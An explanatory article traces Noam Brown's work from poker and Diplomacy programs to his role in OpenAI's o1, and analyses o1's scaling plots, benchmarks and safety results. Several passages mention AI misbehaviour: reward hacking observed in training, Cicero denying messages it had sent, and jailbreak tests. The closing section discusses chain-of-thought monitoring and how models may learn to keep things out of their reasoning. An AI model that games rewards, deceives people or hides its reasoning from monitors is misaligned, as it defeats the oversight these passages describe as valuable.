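# Noam Brown and the release of OpenAI's o1

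## Brown's research on games and the move to OpenAI

Noam Brown is an AI researcher who built some of the first programs to beat top professionals at poker. He joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2023 and helped develop o1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. Brown was still at the company in November 2026, when Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reported his advice that promising students leave university early for AI labs.

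### Language models and two kinds of compute

A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes a reply by predicting one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of its training. The network predicts the next token in many passages, and after each batch a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions slightly. In the years before o1, labs improved their models largely by making pretraining bigger, with more parameters, text and chips.

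In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A poker program can learn this way by playing against copies of itself, with the chips it wins as the score. For a language model, an attempt might be a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and the score might depend on whether the final answer is right.

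A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Ilge Akkaya, another o1 researcher, explained the term on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, with the example of an integral. Most people need pencil and paper to solve one, and simplify the expression line by line until they have a number. Those lines are the chain of thought. Writing them helps an LLM reach the answer because every extra token means another pass through the network, and each pass can use the text already written.

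Train-time compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model. Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question. A model that writes ten thousand tokens before answering uses far more of it than one that replies at once. Brown usually calls using more computation per answer "thinking for longer". Since his work on poker, much of his argument has concerned how much training a given amount of test-time compute can replace.

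### Poker

Brown came to that question as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on no-limit Texas hold'em with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm. Research labs entered their poker programs in an annual competition, and in *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, Brown says it became a contest to build bigger models. A model in this setting was a strategy computed in advance that gave the probability of folding, calling or raising in each situation. Hold'em has far too many situations to list, so programs considered only certain bet sizes and grouped similar hands together, with finer groupings in bigger models.

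In 2015 the Carnegie Mellon group matched its program Claudico against four top poker professionals over 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, a heavy defeat by professional standards. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.) Claudico played almost entirely from a precomputed strategy, apart from a limited solver for the last round of betting. Brown noticed that the professionals took a long time over their difficult decisions.

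Brown and Sandholm's answer was real-time search, which in poker takes the form of subgame solving. The program still computes a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, called the "blueprint". Partway through a hand, it stops looking up its moves in the blueprint and treats the rest of the hand as a new, much smaller game. It uses the cards on the table and the bets so far to work out how likely each player is to hold each possible pair of cards, then computes a new strategy for the rest of the hand in much finer detail than the blueprint. If the opponent then bets an amount that the program had not included, it solves again with that bet added. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size in their precomputed strategy.

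In poker, unlike in chess, how to play a strong hand depends on how one would have played a weak one. If a player bets big only with good cards, everyone else will fold. A strategy for the rest of the hand can therefore look excellent in isolation and still be easy to exploit. In a 2017 paper on "safe" subgame solving, Brown and Sandholm addressed this by requiring, roughly, that the new strategy leave the opponent no better off than the blueprint would have, whatever cards the opponent holds.

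Libratus, which used this method, played four professionals in January 2017, two of whom had also faced Claudico. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands, almost 24 big blinds per 100 better than Claudico's result less than two years earlier. Search doesn't explain all of that improvement, since Libratus also had a more detailed blueprint and a routine that patched weak spots overnight. Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built in 2019 for six-player poker, is clearer evidence for the value of search. Its blueprint cost less than $150 in cloud computing, but with search added, Pluribus beat elite professionals.

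Brown's best-known number comes from his research in this period. On a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that having a program think before acting had helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. He gave this single range for poker, Diplomacy and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The upper figure seems to come from poker. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand had matched a 100,000-fold increase in the model's size and training, whereas he had scaled the models up about a hundredfold in his first three years of doctoral work.

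Brown's scaling plot for poker comes from a medium-sized version of the game in his 2017 paper with Sandholm, not from the match against the professionals. In a smaller game, a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against any given strategy. Researchers can plot that loss against model size, with and without search, and estimate how large a model without search would have to be to match one with it. The 100,000 figure is presumably an extrapolation, since it is hard to imagine anyone training a poker program large enough to check it.

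The poker result is impressive, but it shows very little about language models beyond giving a reason to look for a similar effect there. A poker program has the rules, can play out imagined continuations, and can score each one in chips, while a question typed into a chatbot comes with no simulator and often no score. There is also no reason to expect the exchange rate in one game to hold in another domain, or even at another point on the same curve. Brown told Latent Space that the reasoning approach would have added almost nothing to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because a model has to reach a certain level before extra thinking helps.

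### Why the search methods did not carry over

Go had shown the same pattern. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown told Sequoia Capital that without this thinking time it was noticeably worse than top humans. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search to explore sequences of possible moves and replies from the current board. It searched promising branches more heavily and used a neural network to estimate who was ahead in each.

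Ordinary tree search works in Go because both players can see the whole board, so each position has a value of its own. In poker, the value of a position depends on what each player believes about the other's cards, and those beliefs depend on how both would play in situations that never came up. This leaves ordinary tree search with no fixed values to pass back up the tree, so Brown needed a different method for poker.

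The poker method also works for only a narrow range of games. It has to track every hand a player might hold, and Texas hold'em, with two hidden cards per player, has only 1,326 possible hands. Omaha, a variant with four hidden cards, is already difficult. In the board game Stratego, each side hides the identity of 40 pieces, so the number of possible arrangements approaches 40 factorial (a 48-digit number). Brown told Latent Space that the poker techniques stop working there.

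Brown's work on the game Diplomacy brought him closer to language research. Seven players compete for control of Europe, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. Cicero, the system that Brown and colleagues at Meta announced in late 2022, ranked in the top 10% of human players. Its language model was small, with about 2.7 billion parameters. A separate planning component predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversation, and chose Cicero's moves. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan.

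Brown recalls that many AI safety researchers liked this arrangement because people could see which actions the messages were meant to serve. The language model was the weak part. Cicero occasionally sent messages denying it had written something that the other player could scroll up and read, and during the project the team came to see how much a larger model would have helped. But a larger model would not have made the planner more general, because the planner searched over Diplomacy moves and could not check a proof or fix a program.

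### From a meal in 2021 to OpenAI

In late 2021, about a year before Cicero's announcement, Brown had a meal with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever asked when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Brown said it was quite far away. He argued that LLMs were very general but had no equally general way of reasoning. Without one, he thought, pretraining would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence, though a quadrillion dollars might be enough.

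Sutskever agreed that pretraining needed something added to it, but he thought general reasoning was maybe not that hard, while Brown considered it a big unanswered research question that would take a long time. Brown told Latent Space that Sutskever had been right and that he had been "convinced incorrectly" himself. Brown had not known that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on RL with this in mind, and he credits them with some of the groundwork for what became o1, known inside the company as Strawberry.

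This whole account relies on Brown's memory of a conversation three and a half years earlier, but it doesn't flatter him, which is some reason to believe it. It surprised the podcast's hosts, who had assumed Brown persuaded OpenAI of his view.

Many people wanted to recruit Brown when he looked for a new job in 2023. According to the May 2025 Reuters report *OpenAI Google xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, he had lunch with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and played poker at the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and an eager investor flew in by private jet to see him. He said that OpenAI's offer was not the best financially, but he chose it because the company would put both people and compute behind the work he was excited about. The compute mattered because an idea about scaling is difficult to test without a lot of it.

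Brown reasoned that game programs had improved enormously by thinking for longer, while ChatGPT responded very fast without really thinking first, so there ought to be a way to bring longer thinking to language models. He told Sequoia Capital that this was easier to say than to do.

He announced the move on 6 July 2023, fourteen months before o1 appeared, in a Twitter thread that laid out this programme. He wrote that after years of research on self-play and reasoning in games such as poker and Diplomacy, he would now investigate how to make the methods truly general. If he succeeded, he wrote, LLMs might one day be 1,000 times better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. His main figure was for the Go program AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. He estimated that search was worth roughly a 100,000-fold increase in pretraining, because the program rated about 5,200 Elo points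 with search and about 3,000 without. This estimate is separate from the poker one, though the two share a number and are easy to confuse.

Brown granted that a general method might make answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive. He argued that some answers would be worth it, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an unsolved problem in mathematics. He also suggested a use in safety research: a lab could spend $1 million running a current model to preview what a more capable future model might do. Brown offered only precedents in the thread for how to build a general method, and he acknowledged that each was specific to its game.

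## How o1 was developed and who is credited

When Brown arrived in mid-2023, people at OpenAI had been trying for years to get language models to reason. Giambattista Parascandolo had joined in 2021 to work on that. He showed some of his old slides in OpenAI's October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which has the same title as the o1 launch post.

### Earlier work at OpenAI

Parascandolo's slides were about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In one problem, a shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and each bag weighs 7 kilograms. When asked for the total weight, GPT-3 answered 46 kilograms, which is just the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and added them to get the right answer, 322. Nobody had trained it to work in steps. In another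 test, GPT-3 had to count the objects in a long list. It gave the correct count a probability of only 2% when it answered at once, but counted correctly when it went through the items one at a time.

The trick was unreliable. GPT-3 once wrote, partway through its reasoning, that a piano is not a musical instrument, and it couldn't sustain a line of thought for long. Parascandolo attributed this to people rarely writing down their inner monologue, which leaves few examples of it in pretraining text. He and others hoped a model could develop its own way of reasoning through RL. Ahmed El-Kishky, another o1 researcher, added in the same talk that a prompt such as "think step by step" gives the user no control over how the model thinks, whereas with RL the model learns to use its chain of thought better.

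When Brown joined OpenAI, he saw internal documents about Sutskever's thinking from 2021, 2022 and earlier. He told the Latent Space podcast that he was impressed by their clear vision of what was needed. One of the hosts asked why Sutskever's early RL work hadn't succeeded, and Brown answered that in many ways it had. The hosts also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that this work was code-named GPT-Zero.

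Hunter Lightman, who joined OpenAI in about early 2022, worked mostly on making models better at mathematics. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that his team was called MathGen, and the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei used the same name for his own team in an interview with Scientific American. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he and his colleagues had built various "bespoke systems" for solving mathematics problems. These became the standard a more general method had to beat.

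### How backtracking appeared

Brown and several colleagues were each trying different ideas in 2023. They wanted a model that could recognise a mistake, go back and try another approach, and they had many discussions about how to enable this. At some point they decided to at least try letting the model think for longer as a baseline, a simple method to compare their other ideas with. Brown told Sequoia Capital that once the model could think for longer, it developed backtracking and self-correction "almost emergently".

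Lightman remembers one model that the team had trained with the new method and "a bunch of fixes and changes". It scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of the bespoke systems. The team then read its chains of thought and found that, when it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and that it should take a step back.

Lightman had thought he might never see this from a model that only predicts the next token. Such a model can't erase what it has written, so an error in the third line of a solution is still in its input when it writes the fourth. Earlier models tended to continue despite the error. To backtrack, the model has to write a new line that rejects the old one and continue from there.

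RL could produce this behaviour fairly simply. If training rewards correct final answers, it will tend to favour attempts in which the model happens to catch its own mistake. The model also needs room to write the correction and the second attempt, which the longer thinking presumably provided. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not explain at the launch what the baseline consisted of or how it scored the attempts. Readers of a link post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI o1* (2024), were soon asking what the reward signal had been.

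Backtracking was "emergent" in the sense that, as Brown and Lightman describe it, nobody had to build a separate mechanism for it. The researchers were looking for it, however, and pretraining text contains some examples of people correcting themselves. El-Kishky gave much the same account in the October 2024 talk, where he listed error correction, switching strategies and splitting a problem into smaller steps as behaviours that emerged from RL. All three were promoting a new product at the time, but their accounts agree, and Lightman's includes his own earlier doubts.

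Brown says he was convinced by about October or November 2023, three or four months after he announced his move. He describes the progress before then as gradual, with early "signs of life" followed by better ones. The press heard of something similar at almost the same time. On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and he had returned, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the company had a project named Q\*, whose model could solve grade-school mathematics. It also reported that several researchers had written to the board to warn about the project.

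Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was unimpressed, and wrote on 24 November that improving LLMs meant replacing token-by-token prediction with planning, which nearly every top lab was working on. According to Digital Trends' summary of his post, he also said that OpenAI had hired a specific person to address the problem. He evidently meant Brown, who had left Meta for OpenAI that summer.

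LeCun knew Brown's research well, so his remark is decent evidence of why OpenAI wanted Brown. It is much weaker evidence of what Q\* was, because LeCun was guessing from outside OpenAI. His description also fits Brown's game programs better than it fits o1. Cicero had a separate planner, while o1 still predicts one token at a time and does any planning in the text it generates.

### The arguments inside OpenAI

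OpenAI's researchers disagreed about what they had found. Brown told Latent Space that many of them valued reasoning and RL mainly for data efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. They expected to run out of useful training text before they ran out of computing power, so they saw value in any method that got more from the same data. On this view, the long chains of thought were mostly a way to train a better model.

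Brown cared more about what happened after training. If a finished model keeps improving as it thinks for longer, its developer can get better answers to hard questions without training a new model. He grants that the method was more data-efficient, but says it was also equivalent to a huge increase in compute. The two views lead to different experiments. Someone interested in data efficiency would mostly compare models trained on the same problems, while someone interested in test-time compute would give one model more and more time to think.

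OpenAI was smaller in 2023 and shorter on computing power, so any resources it gave to the reasoning work had to come from another project. Brown calls the decision to shift resources a "very controversial, very difficult call" that made some people unhappy. Colleagues questioned whether the approach would generalise and whether the company was focusing on it too much. One researcher left for a competing lab during this period, thinking that OpenAI was giving its Strawberry models too much importance. After the launch, the new employer changed its whole research agenda in response, and the researcher told Brown that perhaps the work was a big deal after all.

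Almost all of this history comes from Brown, whose side of the argument turned out well. A colleague who preferred the data-efficiency view might tell it differently. Brown's broader claim that the investment was a gamble is easier to believe, because he credits OpenAI's leadership with taking it. He told Sequoia Capital that much of the earlier research hadn't succeeded and that the leadership kept investing anyway.

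According to TechCrunch, OpenAI set up an "Agents" team under the researcher Daniel Selsam after the 2023 breakthrough to develop the approach, and later absorbed the team's work into the larger o1 project. As Lightman understands it, the project was code-named "Strawberry" because someone in the room was eating a box of strawberries when a name was needed. Internet users were making fun of chatbots at the time for failing to count the letter r in "strawberry", and Brown says this made the team fear a leak.

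Even close to the launch, people at OpenAI debated how the public would react to a model that was much better at mathematics but not better at everything. Brown was unsure whether anyone would notice the scaling result, which he considered more important than the model.

### What the credits show

OpenAI's published credits for o1 list 21 foundational contributors, 47 core contributors and more than 90 others under reasoning research. Brown is one of the foundational contributors, along with Sutskever, Selsam, Lightman, Parascandolo, El-Kishky and Akkaya. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so Brown's position near the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

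A separate heading lists seven research leaders: Jerry Tworek, whose name is marked "overall", Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, Lukasz Kaiser, Mark Chen, Liam Fedus and Wojciech Zaremba. Brown is not among them. Some of the seven had senior roles in related work before o1. At a 2023 event, OpenAI introduced Chen as its head of frontiers research, with a focus on multimodal and reasoning research, and Pachocki as the leader of GPT-4's training.

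The list is good evidence that Brown was important to o1 and that he did not run the project. It shows little else, since OpenAI doesn't say what any of the 21 people did.

Altman was more specific in an undated blog post praising Pachocki and Sidor, who he thinks have had too little public credit. He wrote that, together with "Ilya and Lukasz" (presumably Sutskever and Kaiser), they drove the initial ideas that led to the reasoning breakthrough. He doesn't mention Brown, but this is weak evidence about Brown's role because the post was a tribute to two other people. Altman's account is consistent with the credit that Brown gives Sutskever.

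The best account of what Brown added comes from Lightman, who told Sequoia Capital that when Brown joined, all of their early one-on-one meetings seemed to be about the power of test-time compute. Several times during the project, Brown would ask, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?" The team would try it, the model would improve, and Brown would look at them as if it were strange that they hadn't already done it. Lightman was probably being somewhat generous, since this was a friendly interview and Brown was sitting beside him. But the memory is specific, and he offered it to correct Brown, who he thought was understating his own role.

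Brown held this view before he joined OpenAI. Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), a podcast from his last months at Meta, has "the power of spending compute at inference time" in its subtitle. Parascandolo had also run a small experiment in test-time compute at OpenAI about two years before Brown arrived. One of his first plots there showed how often GPT-3 solved mathematics problems as he sampled more answers, with and without an instruction to show its work.

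Brown seems to have pushed harder than most of his colleagues to take the idea that a model could do better by thinking first to a much larger scale, and he expected this to work because of the poker results. He probably did not introduce the idea to OpenAI, and there is no sign that he invented the training method. Outsiders can't tell how much later o1 would have appeared without him. The team tried longer thinking as a baseline, and someone else might well have suggested it.

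### How Brown became the public face of o1

Brown explained the release in a thread on launch day, and people following the news immediately treated him as a main source. The LessWrong link post linked to OpenAI's pages and to posts by Altman, OpenAI and Brown. He then appeared on podcasts, gave a TED talk, and later lectured at universities including Stanford. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about his newer work on systems of many AI agents (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*).

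Other contributors also spoke publicly. Lightman and Akkaya joined Brown on the Sequoia Capital podcast, where Akkaya explained much of how the model works. Parascandolo, El-Kishky and Hongyu Ren gave the October 2024 talk without Brown. At OpenAI's event with the mathematician Terence Tao, a speaker named Mark, presumably Chen, outlined the o1 models.

Brown probably stood out partly because he was already well known for Libratus and Cicero, while most of the other 20 were not known outside the field, and Sutskever, the most famous of them, had left OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI's secrecy may also have helped. The Sequoia hosts acknowledged at the start that their guests could say only so much about how o1 worked. Brown could talk freely about poker and Go, where the research was public, and use them to give listeners a reason for o1's success without revealing its training method.

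Descriptions of Brown's role in o1 grew over time. Patel introduced him as one of its foundational contributors, which matches the official credits. *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), a translation of the interview published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, calls him OpenAI's "father of reasoning" (推理之父) in the headline and its "godfather of reasoning" in the text. InfoQ's *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说* (林, 2026) calls him "the founder of o1" (o1 奠基人). That phrase may be a shortened form of the official credit, since the QbitAI translation of "foundational contributor" uses the same Chinese word for laying a foundation, but it leaves out the other 20 people who share that credit.

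Francois Chaubard, an American interviewer, named a theory after Brown. *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, The Transcript Desk's 2026 transcript of the interview, spells it "gnomeism", evidently a mishearing of "Noamism". The theory was that once developers have used up the internet's text, they can have models generate solutions to problems with checkable answers and learn from the ones that pass. Brown replied that this was incomplete because it left out inference compute, which Lightman remembers him pressing for. Much of the work behind the training method Chaubard described was done by other people.

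## What OpenAI reported in September 2024

OpenAI announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024 in a post titled "Learning to Reason with LLMs". OpenAI reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking, and that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining. The evidence was two plots, a set of benchmark scores and a table of safety tests. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or algorithm details, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the work from the post.

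### The two plots

The vertical axis of both plots is o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong US high-school students. OpenAI used AIME because recent models did so well on two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that it could no longer tell them apart by their scores. Accuracy means pass@1, the share of problems the model gets right with a single attempt at each. The horizontal axis is train-time compute on the left plot and test-time compute on the right. On both, the dots rise in a fairly straight line.

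The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by a fixed amount, where a step on an ordinary axis would add a fixed amount. A straight line on such a plot fits the formula

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. Every further gain of the same size costs the same multiple of compute, so steady gains in accuracy require exponentially growing costs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that this kind of axis is very unusual, and that at first glance the plots look like ordinary healthy progress.

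On the test-time plot, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute. That is 30 points per tenfold increase, so each additional 10 points takes about 2.2 times as much compute. If a score of 20% takes one unit of compute per problem, 30% takes about 2.2 units, 70% takes about 46 and 80% takes 100. Going from 70% to 80% therefore takes more than fifty extra units, compared with about one for going from 20% to 30%. When Sequoia Capital's hosts asked Brown about near-infinite compute, he said that thinking for longer clearly runs into diminishing returns.

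The hundredfold range comes from an outsider's measurement, because OpenAI left the numbers off both horizontal axes. OpenAI later published a version with relative units, which confirmed the range but didn't give the absolute amounts. Readers of the original post therefore couldn't tell how much compute it took to answer a problem at 80% accuracy, or how large the RL run was compared with pretraining. OpenAI also didn't explain how it controlled how long the model thought.

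Even so, a smooth line over a hundredfold range suggests that the improvement was not a lucky result at one setting, and it gives a developer some basis for predicting the effect of the next tenfold increase. But the line covers only one exam, and it has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

### What the slopes imply

The lines on the two plots are not equally steep. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an essay of October 2025, worked out what the difference would mean for the cost of further progress. A hundredfold increase in RL compute took o1 only from about 33% to 66%, so the slope was roughly half that of the test-time plot. Half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more test-time compute, or about 10,000 times more RL compute. (Taken literally, 33 points per hundredfold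 increase gives a figure nearer 4,000, so 10,000 is a round number.)

Ord checked this against OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. A plot from its launch video shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, first for o1 and then for o3. The slope is close to that of the original plot. Ord also compared the models at different answer lengths. OpenAI had used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 could match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as expected from the slopes.

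On these numbers, RL looks like an inefficient way to use compute, but scaling it up was inexpensive at first because labs had used so little of it. As an illustration, Ord suggests that RL might have added 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3. That tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total training cost by less than 10%, while getting the same improvement from longer answers would have tripled the cost of every answer. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point.

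Ord expected most later gains to come from longer and more expensive answers. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, his fuller version of the essay, published in November, allowed for "another jump or two" from cheap RL after GPT-5, rather than just one. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* looked at how fast labs were increasing their RL compute and reached a compatible conclusion, that there was room for more but probably not for many further tenfold increases.

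The slope measurements seem sound to methodical readers of the plots, but the forecast based on them is much less secure. The public RL curves cover only AIME. Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL from other changes between the two models, and he infers GPT-5's extra RL compute from the pattern the comparison is supposed to confirm. His estimate that RL would need a millionfold increase to match one GPT generation depends partly on a 2021 study of board games, and exchange rates from games may not apply to language models.

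Test-time compute can also produce training data. If the next model learns from long solutions that pass a check, as in the theory Chaubard named after Brown, it may reach the same answers in fewer tokens, and the need for so much compute at test time may be temporary. Ord's slopes describe particular training runs, and a better training method could change them.

Models have kept improving. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Patel put the total at 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. That is an enormous amount of test-time compute, as Ord would have expected, but Brown gave most of the credit to the strength of the underlying model. Outsiders can't judge how much of that strength came from RL.

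### The benchmark scores

OpenAI compared o1 and o1-preview with GPT-4o, its main model at the time.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt (pass@1) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers (cons@64) | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, one attempt | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

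GPQA Diamond is a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Codeforces is a competitive programming site with chess-style ratings, and MMLU is a broad test across 57 subjects. GPT-4o's AIME score is 12% (1.8 problems out of 15) in the post's text but 9.3% in the table. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

The post opens with three claims about o1: it ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, placed among the top 500 US students on AIME, and beat people with PhDs on GPQA. All three describe a model the public couldn't use until 5 December. The model people could try when the post came out, o1-preview, ranked in the 62nd percentile on Codeforces and solved fewer than half of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI said it was releasing an early version, but a reader who remembered only the opening would have expected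 too much of it. The o1 scores also come from its maximum thinking setting unless OpenAI noted otherwise.

The gains were uneven. On the physics questions in GPQA, o1 scored 92.8% with one attempt, against 59.5% for GPT-4o, but in biology the score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. On MMLU, o1 did slightly worse than o1-preview. Human raters who compared anonymous answers for OpenAI strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. In separate testing, ARC Prize found only modest scores on its own puzzles, ARC-AGI.

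OpenAI itself recruited the PhD-level experts who took GPQA, and cautioned that beating them didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". Brown made the same point to Sequoia Capital. He said a test score is a fair proxy for a person's wider ability, but means something different when an AI takes the test. A physicist who does well on GPQA can probably also plan an experiment, but a high score doesn't show whether o1 could.

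### Thinking longer and trying more often

The AIME results reflect two uses of test-time compute. A model can write a longer chain of thought in a single attempt, or make many attempts and choose among the answers. The test-time plot uses pass@1, so it presumably shows the effect of longer chains of thought. Other scores in the post depend on repeated attempts.

With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on AIME, or 11.1 problems out of 15. When OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, the score rose to 83%. This kind of voting works well on AIME because every answer is a whole number, so identical answers are easy to count. It can pick the right answer even if most attempts are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are scattered, but more votes don't help if the model keeps making the same mistake.

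OpenAI got 93%, or 13.9 problems, by making 1,000 attempts at each problem and re-ranking them with a learned scoring function, a component trained to judge answers. This can select a correct answer that appears only a few times, provided the function scores it highly. The claim about the top 500 students is based on the 13.9 score. The comparison favours o1 because a student sits the exam only once, and OpenAI didn't say where a score of 11.1 would have placed.

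Repeated attempts helped the weaker model, GPT-4o, much less. Voting among 64 answers raised its score from 9.3% to 13.4%, still far below o1's score on a single attempt. The post doesn't give token counts, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute. But GPT-4o's small gain makes it hard to explain o1's improvement as just the effect of giving the old model more tries.

OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours to solve six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit using the public test cases, further tests that the model had written, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added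 about 57 points.

With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection. No contestant could submit that many programs, so this isn't a gold-medal performance. But it shows that the model could often write a good program somewhere among thousands, and that much of the difficulty lay in identifying it, which the contest's own grader did in this test.

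### Safety results

The safety table compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, the model that people could use. GPT-4o already responded safely to 99.0% of ordinary harmful requests, and o1-preview did so for 99.5%. On harder cases, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% to 93.4%. On StrongREJECT, an outside jailbreak benchmark, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84.

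A model could do well on all of these tests by refusing every request, so OpenAI also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. o1-preview complied with these slightly more often than GPT-4o did, 93% against 91% on the internal set. This result makes the improvement more convincing, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

OpenAI attributed these results to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them in context. A reasoning model can work out what the user is really asking and which rule applies before it answers, whereas a model that replies at once has to recognise a disguised request immediately. This explanation is plausible, but the table can't rule out other differences between the two models as the cause. The tests also concern bad requests from users, so they reveal little about whether a model might pursue a bad aim of its own. In the same section,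 OpenAI mentioned that it had seen "interesting instances of reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

### The hidden chain of thought

Users of o1-preview could not read its chain of thought and instead saw a summary written by a model. OpenAI said it decided this after considering user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for safety. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

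OpenAI hoped that the chain of thought would be an honest record of how the model reached its answer. If so, a developer could monitor the model by "reading its mind", looking for signs that, for example, it was manipulating the user. OpenAI argued that this works only if the model is free to write what it thinks, so it couldn't train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. The raw text might then contain objectionable material, which OpenAI didn't want to show.

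This is in some tension with the safety section, where OpenAI describes building its policies into the chain of thought. Presumably it taught the model to consider the rules without penalising it for unwelcome thoughts, but OpenAI doesn't explain the distinction in the post.

Monitoring doesn't require secrecy either, since OpenAI could have read the chains of thought and also shown them to users. The safety case for hiding them depends on the further claim that public access would put the company under pressure to clean up the text, making it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. Competitive advantage is a more direct reason for hiding them. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) interpreted the competitive motive as a wish to stop others from training their models on o1's reasoning.

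Willison was unhappy with the decision. OpenAI charged developers for the hidden tokens and suggested allowing about 25,000 of them for suitable prompts, but developers couldn't inspect them. This took away one of the best ways to find out why a complex prompt had gone wrong.

Brown told Sequoia Capital that he didn't think the decision had been contentious inside OpenAI. He compared it to keeping private a frontier model's weights, the parameters that let anyone who has them run the model. The comparison works better for competition than for users. A rival with enough of o1's reasoning could train a model to imitate it and get some of the benefit of having the weights. But a chain of thought might also help a user understand why the model gave a particular answer, which the weights would not.

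For some time the bet on monitoring looked good. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last.

By September 2026 Brown was warning that chain of thought was getting worse, and one chapter of his interview with Patel is titled "Chain of thought is degrading". According to 许's Chinese account of the interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, Brown still regarded readable reasoning as close to the best case for safety, but said OpenAI was seeing signs of decline and trying to find the causes. One danger he described, which OpenAI had raised in 2024, is that each time developers act on something they see in a chain of thought, they put a little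 pressure on the model to keep such things out of it. He thought monitoring could buy time, but developers would still have to solve the underlying problem of giving models the right aims.

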